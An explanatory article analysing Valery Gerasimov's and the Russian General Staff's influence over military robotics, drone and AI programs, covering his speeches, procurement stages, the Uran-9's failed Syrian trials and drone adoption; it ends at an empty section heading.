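# Valery Gerasimov and the General Staff in Russia's military robotics and AI programs

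## Who decides on military robots and AI in Russia, and what can the General Staff do?

Valery Gerasimov has been Chief of the General Staff of the Russian Armed Forces and first deputy minister of defense since 9 November 2012. The two posts make him Russia's most senior serving officer. The General Staff is the part of the Defense Ministry that plans and directs the armed forces. During his tenure, the ministry has opened a research center for military robots, written plans for unmanned machines and begun to organize its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Gerasimov has publicly asked for such weapons. It is harder to establish whether Russia got any of them because he asked, since many people are involved between the first request for a Russian weapon and its first use by a unit.

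Broadly, General Staff officers work out what the forces need and plan what they should receive. Other people control the budget, sign the contracts and build the machines.

### The chief and his two superiors

The president appoints the chief of the General Staff, who serves for as long as the president wants him. The chief is also first deputy defense minister, which places him below the defense minister, a post Sergei Shoigu held until Andrei Belousov replaced him in May 2024. In *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces*, Waller and Gorenburg (2024) conclude that neither role gives the chief the final word on decisions that go beyond running military operations. Both wrote for CNA, a federally funded US research organization that serves the Navy and other defense agencies.

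A 2009 reform left military planning and the conduct of war with the General Staff and gave budgeting, procurement and training to other parts of the military structure. Before that, defense ministers and chiefs of the General Staff fought over their responsibilities. In the late 1990s the minister, Igor Sergeev, wanted primacy for the strategic missile forces, while the chief, Anatoly Kvashnin, favored the ground forces. Kvashnin outlasted Sergeev in office. The current division matters a good deal for robots because the officers who state the requirements do not control the budget or procurement.

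Gerasimov has direct access to Putin. In July 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Gerasimov had given his daily report to Putin by telephone that morning and that the two men also meet almost every day, according to Российская газета's *Герасимов доложил Путину о результатах массированного ответного удара по Киеву* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper. That day's report was about a missile and drone strike on Kyiv, which fits Waller and Gorenburg's judgment that a chief is unlikely to use his direct channel for anything except operational business. Policy questions normally reach the president through the defense minister, who sits in the cabinet and on the Security Council. Outsiders do not know whether Gerasimov and Putin ever discuss robots.

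Gerasimov has held his post for an unusually long time. He was still in office at 70 in August 2026, past the traditional retirement age of 65 for top generals, partly because the government had removed the age limit for senior posts in the ministry. In October 2026 he was still briefing Putin as chief, according to *Герасимов* (2026), an item from the Russian state outlet RT. Despite his long tenure, decisions in the Russian military do not rest with the chief and his immediate subordinates alone, as Gorenburg, Waller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Russia's Next Top General*. The commanders-in-chief of the services, such as the ground forces and the navy, are responsible for the future design of their own forces. Commanders of the military districts train the armies on their territory and have a strong say in how those armies fight in Ukraine.

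Putin also intervenes directly in the organization of unmanned warfare. In August 2026 he named the head of a new drone warfare branch and a single chief of logistics, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Reshuffling of Top Military Leadership* (2026). He presented the changes as adjustments to the ministry's structure in light of the war.

### Which powers have a legal basis

The main legal text is Presidential Decree No. 631 of 23 July 2013, which sets out the General Staff's tasks. Waller and Gorenburg translate the list as it stood in February 2024. The tasks range from intelligence to conscription, and none mentions robots or AI by name. One item makes the General Staff responsible for planning the supply of the main types of weapons and equipment to the armed forces, and another for planning the development of the forces as a whole. Two more concern the command system, including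 communications and automated control.

Analysts usually credit the General Staff with four kinds of influence over weapons, and the decree supports them unevenly.

The regulations under the decree clearly have the General Staff determine which types of weapons each service needs, and they make its chief personally responsible for a unified policy on military technology. The task list's item on supply also clearly gives the General Staff a role in armament planning, though planning supply does not amount to buying weapons. The General Staff also appears to propose technical requirements and advise the minister on whether a finished weapon meets them. Outside analysts have inferred this last role, which the task list does not include as a separate item.

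Forecasting future war is not a listed task either, but it falls under the broader duty of defense planning. The chief's responsibility for organizing defense research gives the General Staff some further basis for doing it. In practice, the General Staff has its own research institutions, including the Center for Military-Strategic Studies at its academy. Waller and Gorenburg report that its recent work on doctrine has turned to uncrewed systems.

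The list also doesn't mention drawing lessons from operations, which the General Staff can do because it runs them. In January 2023, Putin put Gerasimov directly in charge of the war in Ukraine while keeping him as chief of the General Staff. A commander who sees every day which machines work has influence even without a decree granting it.

Gerasimov's own account of his powers is close to the legal one. Interfax's *General Staff working out Russian military development plans* (2014) reports that in January 2014 he told the Academy of Military Sciences, a learned society where he regularly speaks about future war, that coordinating concepts and plans for military development was a General Staff task. He added that a regulatory document setting out the aims and tasks of that development was under consideration. His claim to coordinate plans did not extend to choosing suppliers or releasing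 money.

In 2024 the General Staff had a directorate for building up and developing unmanned aerial systems, headed by a major general. Waller and Gorenburg place it among the narrow technical directorates, well below those for operations and intelligence. They list no equivalent directorate for unmanned ground vehicles. The General Staff does have a good legal basis for a role in command-post AI, because the decree puts it in charge of automated control of the forces.

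### What Russian officers mean by a robot

The Russian military calls an unmanned machine together with its control equipment a *robototekhnicheskiy kompleks*, or robotic complex (RTK). *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army, collects definitions from several decades of Russian military writing. They disagree on the most important point, which is what makes such a machine a robot.

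A 1983 Soviet military dictionary defined a robot as an automatic machine, with sensors, moving parts and a control unit, that can act purposefully as conditions change and take over some or all of an operator's functions. A 2017 article in the Russian army's journal used a less demanding definition, under which a robot takes in information from its surroundings and then acts, either autonomously or with an operator at a control panel. A 2019 article in *Military Thought*, another Russian military journal, used a much stricter one, requiring a system with AI that functions independently of a human and follows a program it has itself created. A mine-clearing vehicle that a soldier steers by radio can be a robot under the 2017 definition but not under the 2019 one.

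The 2019 paper also divides robotic complexes into three classes. A small tracked vehicle that carries ammunition to a forward trench can illustrate all three.

- A *programmed* vehicle follows a route that someone fixed beforehand. If a shell has cratered the road, it has no answer.
- An *adaptive* vehicle adjusts itself to changing conditions by drawing on a set of situations known in advance. Its designers expected craters, so it drives around them.
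- An *intelligent* vehicle organizes its own actions in real combat. Given the task of supplying the trench, it would choose the route and the moment, and cope with events that nobody had listed. The human mostly watches, and perhaps decides on the conduct of the operation.

The scale measures autonomy, the degree to which a machine carries out a function without a human operator. A machine's autonomy can differ from one function to another, so a vehicle may steer itself while a person makes every decision about shooting.

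A remote-controlled vehicle needs no AI, because an operator watches its camera feed and sends it commands by radio or cable. Military AI is software that does work that would otherwise require human perception or judgment, such as recognizing a tank in an image or proposing a plan of attack. It can run inside a robot or in a headquarters with no robots nearby.

Most of the Russian ground robots in Thomas's survey relied on remote control. Russian authors wrote in 2019 that only a human, working by remote control, could decide to open fire. Even with Unikum, a system meant to control ten robotic complexes at once, divide roles among them and search for targets, an operator remained responsible for the attack. Thomas judged full autonomy to be a goal and not yet a capability. His assessment came a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and was based more on what Russian specialists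 wrote than on outside measurements. The "robots" promised by Russian generals or in Russian plans may therefore be no more than tracked vehicles controlled by radio.

### From a request to a trench

The steps below are a simplified version of the orderly peacetime process the army would use to get that ammunition carrier. In Ukraine, units have also skipped most of these steps by taking machines directly from volunteers and small workshops.

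The process starts when units report that they lose drivers on the last few kilometers to the front. The ground forces command turns this into a request, and the General Staff weighs it against its own view of future war and everything else the forces want. Gerasimov's formal powers are strongest at this stage, where he can raise the carrier's priority or let it fall.

Next the carrier needs a place in the state armament program, the long-term plan for buying weapons. The General Staff contributes its supply plan, and the Defense Ministry negotiates with the finance ministry. The Military-Industrial Commission, a body under the president that brings together ministers and arms industry heads, reconciles what the military wants with what the factories can make. The president approves the result. Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced military technology in Russia*, describe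 a program that runs to 2027 and call Russia an outlier among major powers for its state-driven, top-down model of innovation. In such a system, a machine left out of the program has few other sources of money, at least in peacetime.

If the carrier depends on unproven technology, such as navigation without satellite signals, the Advanced Research Foundation may take up that part. The foundation, a state fund for high-risk defense research, is often compared with the US agency DARPA. Its job is to show that a technology can work, not to equip the army. The ministry's own Main Robotics Research and Testing Center (the robotics research center) studies how the forces might use such a vehicle and helps turn the need into technical requirements, such as load, range and resistance to jamming.

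A deputy defense minister oversees armaments, and officials in that part of the ministry place the development contract. A manufacturer then designs the carrier and builds prototypes. At this stage the General Staff can do little except wait, and even a clear requirement from its chief may go unmet if the manufacturer can't deliver. Bendett and colleagues note that the arms industry has limited ability to produce new systems, and they trace many "new" ones back to Soviet designs of the 1980s and 1990s. They add that industry can deliver when the need is pressing, as it did when it built up a drone sector after the 2008 war with Georgia.

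The maker then tests the carrier, and the state tests it after that. The robotics research center is among the bodies that carry out trials. At this stage, the General Staff appears to have a say in whether the carrier meets the military requirement. The minister decides whether to accept it into service, except for the most important weapons, which the country's political leadership may decide on. Ministry officials then buy a production batch through the state defense order, the annual part of the armament program.

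In the final stage, the General Staff plans which formations receive the robots, and the service and district commanders train the crews. Reports on which machines break down and which prove useful are then sent back up the chain of command. In Syria this feedback was quick because engineers from the arms industry deployed alongside the troops to test new equipment in combat. Bendett and colleagues describe the experience gained there as a guide to later procurement.

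The General Staff therefore has the most influence at the start of the process, when officers state what they need, and at the end, when they distribute and use the resulting systems. Others control most of the long stage in between, which covers funding, contracts and engineering.

### Four grades of evidence

All this affects how much any piece of evidence can prove about Gerasimov himself.

Gerasimov's speeches are the most plentiful kind of evidence and the weakest. They show what he wanted, or what he wanted an audience to hear. In the October 2026 briefing, he told Putin that Russian air defenses destroy more than 98% of Ukrainian drones every day, and RT printed the number as he gave it. RT's report is good evidence that he made the claim, but poor evidence that the figure is accurate.

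An order is better evidence of Gerasimov's role because it shows him using a power he has and obliging other people to act, though it does not show that they succeeded. A signed plan is stronger in one respect, because it commits the state to dates, quantities or money. If the minister or the president signed it, the plan is primarily evidence of their decision, and it shows Gerasimov's share only if it contains some trace of the General Staff's work.

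A fielded system, one that troops have received and use, is the best proof that a program delivered. But it may be very little evidence of who brought it about, because so many bodies handled it along the way. The convincing evidence of Gerasimov's influence would be a specific request from him that soon appears in an order or plan, followed by the arrival of a machine that matches it.

Such chains will be rare in public sources even if they exist. General Staff orders are mostly secret, and in September 2021 Russia's Federal Security Service also restricted the sharing of many kinds of unclassified military information. The lack of a public order from Gerasimov is therefore weak evidence that he gave none, though it is no reason to assume that he did.

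## What did Gerasimov ask for in robots and AI?

Between 2013 and 2019, Gerasimov mostly asked for drones, defenses against drones and a faster link between sensors and weapons. He said much less about ground robots and rarely mentioned AI. Most of the evidence comes from his annual speech to the Academy of Military Sciences, which tended to mix forecasts about future war, requests to researchers and reports of work already under way. The requests are the best guide to what he wanted, because a forecast may describe another country's army and a report may concern a program that someone else started.

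### From a robotized unit to a count of drones

Gerasimov made his boldest forecast about robots in his best-known speech, in early 2013. He said it was possible that a fully robotized unit, able to conduct military operations independently, would appear in the near future. The Washington Times (2015) carried an English version of the line nearly three years later, quoting someone who said Gerasimov had made the remark "recently". In the article based on the speech, Gerasimov also mentioned research on artificial intelligence. He asked military scholars several questions, including what sort of robots Russia needed and how to fight an enemy that had them, but he didn't announce a program.

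In *General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov*, the US analyst Timothy Thomas (2019) summarizes all seven Academy speeches from 2013 to 2019. He notes that one of the six tables accompanying the 2013 speech covered trends in US Air Force robotics. American machines so seem to have shaped at least part of the forecast, although Gerasimov told the same audience that Russia should develop its own methods and not try to catch up with leading countries. Gerasimov had a low opinion of the people he was asking for help. *Gerasimov Appeals for Military Science to Forge New Forms of Combat* (McDermott, 2019) reports him saying that Russian military science could not compare with its flowering on the eve of the Second World War.

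Gerasimov was more direct in 2014, when he asked military researchers to pay special attention to robotics, along with telecommunications, strategic deterrence and aerospace forces. Thomas's summaries of Gerasimov's Academy speeches in 2015, 2016 and 2017 don't mention robots. Those speeches dealt with the lessons of the Second World War, "hybrid" methods of pressure and the definition of war. The summaries may have left out a passing remark, but probably not a major theme three years in a row.

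In December 2017, Gerasimov wrote in *Military Thought* that the forces had received more than 1,800 drones over five years, for 38 new units and subunits. He said the drones could scout to a depth of 500 km and support strikes, and that jamming equipment carried on drones could block radio communications within a radius of up to 100 km. The article reported progress on decrees that Putin had signed in May 2012, six months before Gerasimov became Chief of the General Staff. Putin's priorities already included drones and "robotized strike systems", so on this point Gerasimov was reporting on an instruction he had inherited.

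According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Is Russia on the Doorstep of the Seventh Military Revolution?*, Shoigu gave a similar figure in March 2018, saying that the army's stock had grown from 160 drones to 1,800. Both figures come from the Defense Ministry, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Did he call Syria the "contours" of future war?

Gerasimov often spoke of Syria as a source of lessons about unmanned systems. In a newspaper interview in December 2017, he said that 60 to 70 Russian drones were in the air there on an average day, helping to coordinate strikes. In March 2018, according to *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military* (Bendett, 2019), he said that the Syrian conflict represented the "contours of future war".

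The translated quotations from his speech that month don't fully support this. In *Gerasimov on Future War* (2018), a collection of Russian news agency excerpts on the blog Russian Defense Policy, the word "contours" follows a list of general features of future conflicts, including precision and robotic weapons, attacks on an enemy's economy and government, and fighting in space and in the information sphere. Syria isn't on the list. *(More) Gerasimov on Future War* (2018), from the same blog, takes his remarks on Syria from the Defense Ministry's newspaper. He said there that independent military specialists saw the conflict as the prototype of a "new generation war", whose main feature was covert action by Syria's foreign enemies, which has nothing to do with robots.

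Elsewhere in the speech, Gerasimov did say that recent local wars and the Syrian operation had given a new impulse to Russian weapons development. Bendett may also have been thinking of another statement from that month. Still, the "contours" line is poor evidence that Gerasimov saw Syria as a preview of robotic war.

### What he announced in March 2018

Gerasimov gave his fullest account of unmanned and automated warfare on 24 March 2018, to the Academy's members at the General Staff's own academy in Moscow. He forecast that future conflicts would involve broad use of precision weapons and other new types, "including robotic ones". He also said that the use of remotely controlled robotic strike systems was already growing.

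Much of the rest was a progress report. Developers were finishing multipurpose drones that would carry out both strikes and reconnaissance, for missions where other weapons were less effective or hard to use. Russian forces were struggling to shoot down drones with existing air defenses, so the country needed "an effective system of counteraction". Some of the new counter-drone equipment relied on what Russian officers call new physical principles, a label for technologies such as directed beams. He said the first systems had begun to reach the troops.

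He also reported on the software and communications that would connect all this. Developers had finished an automated command system for tactical units in 2017, and tank and motorized rifle formations would begin receiving it in 2018. New computer systems, reorganized headquarters and special information-support units had already cut the time needed to prepare a long-range precision weapon for use by a factor of 1.5. He did not say how much of that reduction came from the reorganization.

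Near the end, Gerasimov made a rather general request to researchers for more realistic scenarios and long-range forecasts, and for studies of how the forces should fight in future conflicts. Thomas's summary includes no research task specific to robots or AI. Jamestown Foundation's *Gerasimov Outlines Russian General Staff’s Perspectives on Future Warfare* concludes that much of what he presented as future war was already happening or in development. It adds that talking about future war can be a convenient way for a military chief to play down an army's present weaknesses.

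### From detection to strike

Gerasimov's most specific promise in the 2018 speech concerned an automated reconnaissance-strike system, a network linking sensors, command posts and weapons so that forces can hit a target soon after finding it. He said the work should shorten the cycle from reconnaissance to the destruction of the target by a factor of 2 to 2.5 and make targeting 1.5 to 2 times as accurate.

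The idea goes back to the Soviet Union. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, warned in 1984 that developed countries were acquiring automated systems of this kind. Grau and Bartles, in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, describe the Soviet version as a center that combined intelligence with fire direction and controlled missiles and aircraft carrying guided munitions. A shorter-range tactical version is called a reconnaissance-fire complex. In *Gerasimov on Future War and Modernization Priorities* (2018), written for the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, Bartles suggests that Gerasimov may have been referring to Strelets, a system already in service, which would make what he promised partly an upgrade.

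If a drone spots an enemy rocket launcher and the whole cycle takes ten minutes, making it 2.5 times faster would cut it to four. The breakdown below is invented, but it shows where those six minutes would have to be saved.

| Step | Before | After | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify the launcher | 2 min | 30 s | Flag likely targets in the video |
| Send its position to a command post | 2 min | 15 s | Send coordinates directly, with no voice relay or retyping |
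| Choose a weapon and approve the strike | 3 min | 45 s | List which weapons are in range and loaded |
| Calculate firing data and prepare the weapon | 1 min | 30 s | Calculate the aim and transmit it to the crew |
| Flight to the target | 2 min | 2 min | Nothing, unless a closer or faster weapon is available |
| **Total** | **10 min** | **4 min** | |

Software can't make the missile fly faster, so the time before launch has to shrink from eight minutes to two. That fourfold cut is considerably harder than the 2.5-fold cut in the whole cycle. The benefit would still be large, because a launcher driving away at 30 km/h covers 5 km in ten minutes but only 2 km in four. At the lower end of Gerasimov's range, the cycle would take five minutes, leaving three before launch.

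In the translated quotations, Gerasimov did not say when the cycle starts, so nobody outside the program can check whether it met the target. The cycle might start when a sensor first registers an object or when an analyst confirms what it is, and those moments can be far apart. He also did not specify the type of weapon, the distance or a completion date. An average measured on a training range would mean something different from one measured in combat, where the enemy is jamming the radio links.

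The accuracy goal is even vaguer. If "accuracy" means the error in a target's coordinates, doubling accuracy could mean cutting an error of 40 meters to 20. If it means the share of targets that operators identify correctly, it can double only from 50% or less. Neither is the same as the accuracy of the strike, which also depends on how far the weapon lands from its aim point.

An early English report, Defense One's *Russian Military Chief Lays Out the Kremlin’s High-Tech War Plans*, was less precise. It gave only the top of each range, factors of 2.5 and two, and applied the second to the accuracy of the strike. It also called the network "AI-driven" and compared it to Maven, a US project that uses AI to analyze drone footage, but that was the reporter's description. In the translated agency quotations, Gerasimov speaks of automation and computer systems, never of AI in connection with the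 network. Three of the savings in the table need only reliable data links, a current list of weapons and a ballistic calculator. AI would help most with flagging targets in video, and Gerasimov may well have had that in mind, but he did not say so.

### A war plan or a budget pitch?

Two analysts offered Defense One different readings of the speech that week. Samuel Bendett of CNA saw a plan to push fighting away from Russia's borders. In his view, Russia had built its forces to overwhelm an opponent quickly in short conflicts nearby. The new technology would let them strike deep inside enemy territory, keeping the fighting away from areas where Western precision weapons could do the most damage. He thought unmanned systems were especially suitable for such strikes.

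Mark Galeotti, then at the Institute of International Relations in Prague, called Gerasimov "a lobbyist as much as a soldier". The defense budget was about to shrink, and Galeotti thought Gerasimov was trying to protect it while shifting spending from "older-fashioned metalwork" to communications, reconnaissance and targeting. Galeotti argued that the Kremlin bought the older kind of equipment largely to subsidize arms factories.

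These readings are compatible, because Bendett was explaining what the weapons were for and Galeotti was explaining why Gerasimov talked about them in public. Gerasimov could have been lobbying for a plan he believed in. Bendett also said that Russian leaders were trying to limit military spending and that the plan depended on whether industry could deliver.

Galeotti and Bendett differ somewhat on the kind of war Gerasimov expected. Galeotti thought he was promising massive firepower against foreign incursions meant to stir up revolts against Moscow, a war fought near home. The speech supports Bendett better, because Gerasimov spoke of economic and military sites far from the immediate fighting and of long-range cruise missile groupings covering every strategic direction.

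Galeotti's claim about metalwork is harder to test. Jamestown Foundation's *A New Version of the ‘Gerasimov Doctrine’?* (2019) portrays Gerasimov, a tank officer by background, as a firm supporter of massed armor and heavy guns. The 2018 speech also included new tank units for the airborne forces. He clearly wanted better sensors and networks, but in the published excerpts he does not propose buying fewer tanks to pay for them. Lobbying is a plausible motive for any service chief facing cuts, but in this case it is an inference.

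### The requests of March 2019

Gerasimov's speech of 2 March 2019 contains his clearest requests to researchers. In the long excerpts translated by MEMRI, an American institute that monitors foreign media, he called for a single system of reconnaissance, weapons and command that could strike critical targets in close to real time. He had described the same network in 2018, but this time he gave no numbers. He also wanted wide use of robotic complexes, "primarily UAVs" (drones). Ground robots were at most included in the general term "robotic complexes".

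Gerasimov asked researchers to work out a counter-drone system for the entire armed forces and to make the case for new electronic warfare equipment, to which he assigned the decisive role in defense against drones. He said military science should address digital technologies, robotization, unmanned aircraft and electronic warfare. These excerpts do not mention AI by name.

Gerasimov also described how such requests were supposed to reach the factories. Military research organizations helped write the requirements for weapons and monitored their development from the first drafts to testing. Research assigned by the General Staff had supplied the initial data for military planning for 2021–2025, though he did not say which robots, if any, the data covered. He added that modern weapons were too complex for industry to adjust production quickly once a war began, so troops had to be fully equipped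 in peacetime. This has proved largely wrong for the simple machines that volunteers supply in Ukraine.

Thomas had the impression that Gerasimov kept returning to robots and drones because scientists weren't heeding him. Johnson (2019) offers a simpler explanation in *General Gerasimov on the Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy*, a review for the NATO Defense College. Speeches at such events usually update existing concepts and programs, and Johnson found no surprising announcements in the speech under review. If that is right, repetition is normal and is little evidence that anyone was ignoring Gerasimov.

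### Who would decide to fire?

In the translated excerpts from the 2018 and 2019 speeches and in Thomas's summaries of the Academy speeches, Gerasimov doesn't say whether a human must approve a robot's attack. He also doesn't discuss the risks of autonomy, such as a machine mistaking civilians for soldiers or continuing to attack after losing contact with its operator.

A few of Gerasimov's phrases bear on how much human control he wanted, but they don't settle it. In 2013 he imagined a unit that would act independently. The strike systems he described in 2018 were remotely controlled, which implies an operator but doesn't commit Russia to keeping one. According to *Temas de Estrategia* (2019), a summary of an English translation by the Mexican university UNAM, he also said in 2018 that command systems ensured maximum automation of decision support, decision-making and weapons control. Depending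 on the system, that could mean a computer that recommends a target to an officer or one that selects it alone.

*The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) found that other Russian specialists had also not specified how much autonomy they wanted or for which military functions. They expected autonomy to develop gradually.

Gerasimov may have been more explicit in private. According to Russian Defense Policy, the 2018 press account probably left out parts of his speech, and he would have spoken differently to a purely ministry audience. Stefanovich (2019) describes the published 2019 speech as a version adapted for the general public.

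His later statements add little on robots or AI. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Gen. Gerasimov, in Quotes* (2019) selects remarks from his briefing to foreign military attachés that December. They cover lasers, hypersonic missiles, the Arctic and stealth jets, but not robots, drones or AI. In his reported briefings to Putin in 2026, he mentions drones when giving news from the war. These are small samples from seven years of public appearances, so they don't establish that he avoided the subject, and his position on human control remains unknown.

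## What did the robotics program plan, and what did it deliver?

Russia's robotics program began before Gerasimov publicly asked for robots. On 27 November 2012, the defense minister decided to set up the robotics research center. Gerasimov had been Chief of the General Staff for 18 days and had not yet given the speech that forecast a fully robotized unit. Over the next 14 years, Russian forces received thousands of small drones and a few types of mine-clearing robot. Their best-known armed ground robot failed its trial in Syria, and operators were still steering the ground robots that the army showed Putin in October 2026.

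### Three dates for one research center

The 2012 date comes from *Main Research and Testing Center of Robotics of the MoD RF*, an entry in Army Guide, an online directory of military equipment. The entry also says that the center started work on 1 June 2013. *Russia to develop further robotics amid foreign advanced military robots*, Army Recognition's reprint of a 2016 text from the Russian state news agency TASS, says the ministry created the center under a government resolution of 15 February 2014.

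All three dates can be right. The minister probably created the center inside the ministry in 2012, its staff began work the following summer, and the government then gave it its own legal status. In 2014 the center published a handbook on military robots, cited by Allik and colleagues, as a "federal state budgetary institution", which is a form of separate legal entity. This sequence is an inference, because neither account explains the discrepancy.

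According to TASS, several departments had previously worked on robots without coordination or a clear plan. The center became the ministry's lead body for applied research and testing in the field. By early 2016 its staff were drafting common technical standards and manuals and training specialists, and they planned regular visits to manufacturers to pick out promising designs. They were still looking for a way to decide which missions justified a robot and how many of each kind a force needed. The minister had approved the plan for developing the machines more than a year earlier.

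Army Guide places the center in the ministry's "Military-Scientific Complex" and mentions no link to the General Staff. Gerasimov could have influenced the center's work, since the chief of the General Staff is responsible for organizing defense research, but there is no public evidence that it reported to him.

### What the plans committed Russia to

The main plan was an integrated program called "Robotization 2025", which the defense minister approved in October 2014. TASS also mentions a program the center wrote for developing advanced military robotics to 2025. This is probably the same document under a longer name.

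Little is public about the program beyond its general aims, who signed it and when it was to end. Robots were to reduce casualties, take over dangerous or laborious work and give existing equipment new abilities. Army Recognition's text describes the program as coordinating research but gives no list of machines, delivery schedule or budget.

The center also wrote a concept for using robotic complexes in combat, usually described as running to 2030. TASS mentioned it in 2016 but gave no end date and didn't name who approved it. The General Staff deals more with how troops should fight than with development programs, so if Gerasimov's officers shaped either the program or the concept, it was probably the concept. No published record of their work confirms this.

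Articles by Russian officers give some idea of what the planners had in mind. Thomas summarizes a 2017 proposal by P. A. Dul'nev for storming a town with robots:

- Light ground robots and drones go first, to find the defenders and destroy mortars and heavy machine guns.
- Heavy robots with tank-type armor and bulldozer blades then advance under artillery cover, firing directly at strongpoints, while other machines open passages through the obstacles.
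- Medium and light robots protect this group and cover remote-controlled vehicles that carry explosives up to the target.

Dul'nev acknowledged that each type of robot had its own control system, so the groups could not easily work together, and that the reconnaissance machines could not find underground passages or identify mixed minefields in detail. Another author drew up plans for a robot battalion and a robot regiment the same year. Two engineers predicted in 2019 that robots would help with up to half of all engineering support and cut casualties on dangerous ground missions by 30–35%. These were proposals and forecasts in military journals, and Thomas cites no trial results to support the percentages.

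### Thirty percent of what?

The best-known number in discussions of Russian military robots is 30%. Thomas traces it to a 2017 article in the Russian army's journal, in which S. Popov expected robots to make up 30% of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. Allik and colleagues quote another Russian author, Sergei Makarenko, who wrote a year earlier that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030, and that units with robots would become 2 to 2.5 times as capable.

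Writers may have come to attribute the American figure to Russia as they repeated it, or both countries may have had similar goals. Neither quotation links the number to the plan that the minister signed, so it is safer to treat 30% as what one Russian author expected than as an official target.

The two versions also differ in scope, since Popov's covers all weapons and equipment, which could include drones, while Makarenko's covers only combat vehicles. Counting drones can change the share greatly, as figures from the Tsentr-2026 exercise show. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov told Putin that the forces at the main training range had about 700 pieces of equipment, more than 600 drones and more than 60 robotic systems, Российская газета reported. If those categories don't overlap, drones and robots together made up almost half of the total, while leaving drones out of the count puts the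 robots' share at about 8%.

An exercise held in front of the president probably uses more robots than an ordinary formation has. The ministry has published no count for the whole army, so outsiders cannot check whether Russia met the 2025 target. If the target referred to ground vehicles, Russia almost certainly missed it.

### What worked in Syria

Russia first flew drones around the clock in Syria, starting in 2015. Bendett reports ministry figures of at least 23,000 flights and 140,000 hours in the air. Drones made far more flights than crewed aircraft did. No independent source has confirmed the figures, but the later spread of drones through the army is consistent with heavy use.

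The drones were used mostly for surveillance. They found targets, but crewed aircraft or artillery then had to hit them, which took time and put pilots at risk. A 2021 chapter from the London think tank Chatham House, based partly on CNA data, describes this gap as the reason the ministry pushed for long-range armed drones. Gerasimov was also watching Western forces in Syria. In *Battle Robots Rivalry and the Future of War*, Bendett gives a fuller version of the "contours" line discussed earlier, in which Gerasimov says that the Western intervention there, with its drones and "various robotic systems", formed the contours of the most probable future war.

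On the ground in Syria, Russian engineers used the remote-controlled mine-clearing robots Uran-6, Scarab and Sphera. They had already used ground robots against mines in the North Caucasus and had practiced with the Uran-6 at an exercise in 2015. After Syria, the army began buying these robots for its engineer units, which suggests they were useful. The published accounts don't say how many mines the robots found or missed. Mine clearing is also relatively easy for a remote-controlled vehicle, because the vehicle can move slowly and is usually not under fire.

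### The failure of the Uran-9

The Uran-9 was much more ambitious, a tracked vehicle with an automatic cannon, a machine gun and antitank missiles. Russia tested it in Syria in what the ministry called near-combat conditions. In April 2018 one of the ministry's own research institutes reported that it had performed badly in those tests.

According to Bendett, most of the vehicle's key components malfunctioned, including the weapons, suspension, optics and electrical system. Communications faults also reduced the operator's control range, though Bendett gives no measured ranges or times. Chatham House gives the nominal control range as up to 4 km. Bendett went further a year later, writing that the vehicle had failed on all major criteria, including the engine.

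He thought the worst problem was that an operator looking at screens could not work out quickly enough where the vehicle was and what was happening around it. A better suspension or radio would not fix this, and Bendett wrote that the problem had no current solution. This is unusually good evidence for a Russian weapon, because the ministry's own researchers reported the failure of a machine the ministry was promoting.

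The institute responded by giving such robots a smaller role. For the next 10 to 15 years, Russian ground robots would be used to storm fixed, well-defended positions, in what amounted to a single-use attack. They would always work with other troops, since a breakdown could otherwise wreck the mission. Counting from 2018, that period ends between 2028 and 2033, so the ministry's own specialists were in effect saying that the 2025 program would end before armed ground robots could fight on their own.

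The army went ahead with the Uran-9 anyway. It announced that it would acquire the vehicle, then planned a unit of 20 to study how to use it. At the Zapad-2021 exercise in September 2021, Uran-9s scouted and gave fire support within combined-arms units. The following month the commander of the Ground Forces, Oleg Salyukov, said that the Uran-9 and the lighter Nerekhta would enter service during 2022, as Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for the defense publisher Janes. Their "experimental military service" would determine how many to buy. After the failure in Syria and three more years of work, the army still didn't know how many it wanted. Bendett told Janes that the ministry might treat the Uran-9 as fully expendable, in which case it would need to find a use for a rather expensive machine that it was willing to lose.

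In May 2021, however, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu publicly announced that Russia had begun mass-producing robots with AI that could fight autonomously. He didn't name them, and specialists debated which machines he meant. None of the ground robots that Chatham House describes clearly matches what he announced. The closest is the Marker, an experimental vehicle that the Advanced Research Foundation was using to test autonomous movement.

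### Why drones got ahead

Russia had more than 2,100 military drones in 2019 and planned to add over 300 short-range ones a year, according to ministry figures that Bendett cites. The Russian journalist Aleksei Ramm estimated that the Ground Forces alone had more than 1,500 drones by January 2021, in an article that CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) summarizes. Ramm found drone units in almost every kind of brigade. Artillery units used drones to find targets, missile units to choose and guard launch positions, and railway troops to inspect bridges. Ground robots, apart from mine-clearing ones, were still in trials.

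Bendett's work and CNA's suggest several reasons for the difference. Most of the drones were light, unarmed and fairly cheap, so commanders could lose some and keep going. They improved how the army directed artillery fire, a job it already understood, and their crews had years of practice in Syria. Armed ground robots needed new tactics, and in 2021 Russian specialists were still arguing about whether they belonged in a major battle at all. Some expected heavy artillery to destroy vehicles like the Uran-9. Smaller ground robots also need another vehicle to carry them to the fighting, so some Russian commentators preferred converted tanks and infantry fighting vehicles.

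A drone flying a few hundred meters up also has fewer obstacles to avoid than a ground vehicle among buildings, and it usually has a clearer radio path to its operator.

Russia's large drones also ran years late. The Altius was supposed to fly thousands of kilometers and be fully operational by 2018. Its first developer, the Simonov Design Bureau, used up its budget and asked for more, and the ministry moved key parts of the project to another company. In early 2021 Ramm still thought the delays made it unlikely that the Altius would form squadrons. The army received its first Orion, a smaller armed drone, only in late 2020. The simple machines, including the mine-clearing vehicles, arrived, but the large or heavily armed ones were late or failed. On this evidence, simplicity mattered at least as much as whether a machine flew or operated on the ground.

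### Ground robots in the war against Ukraine

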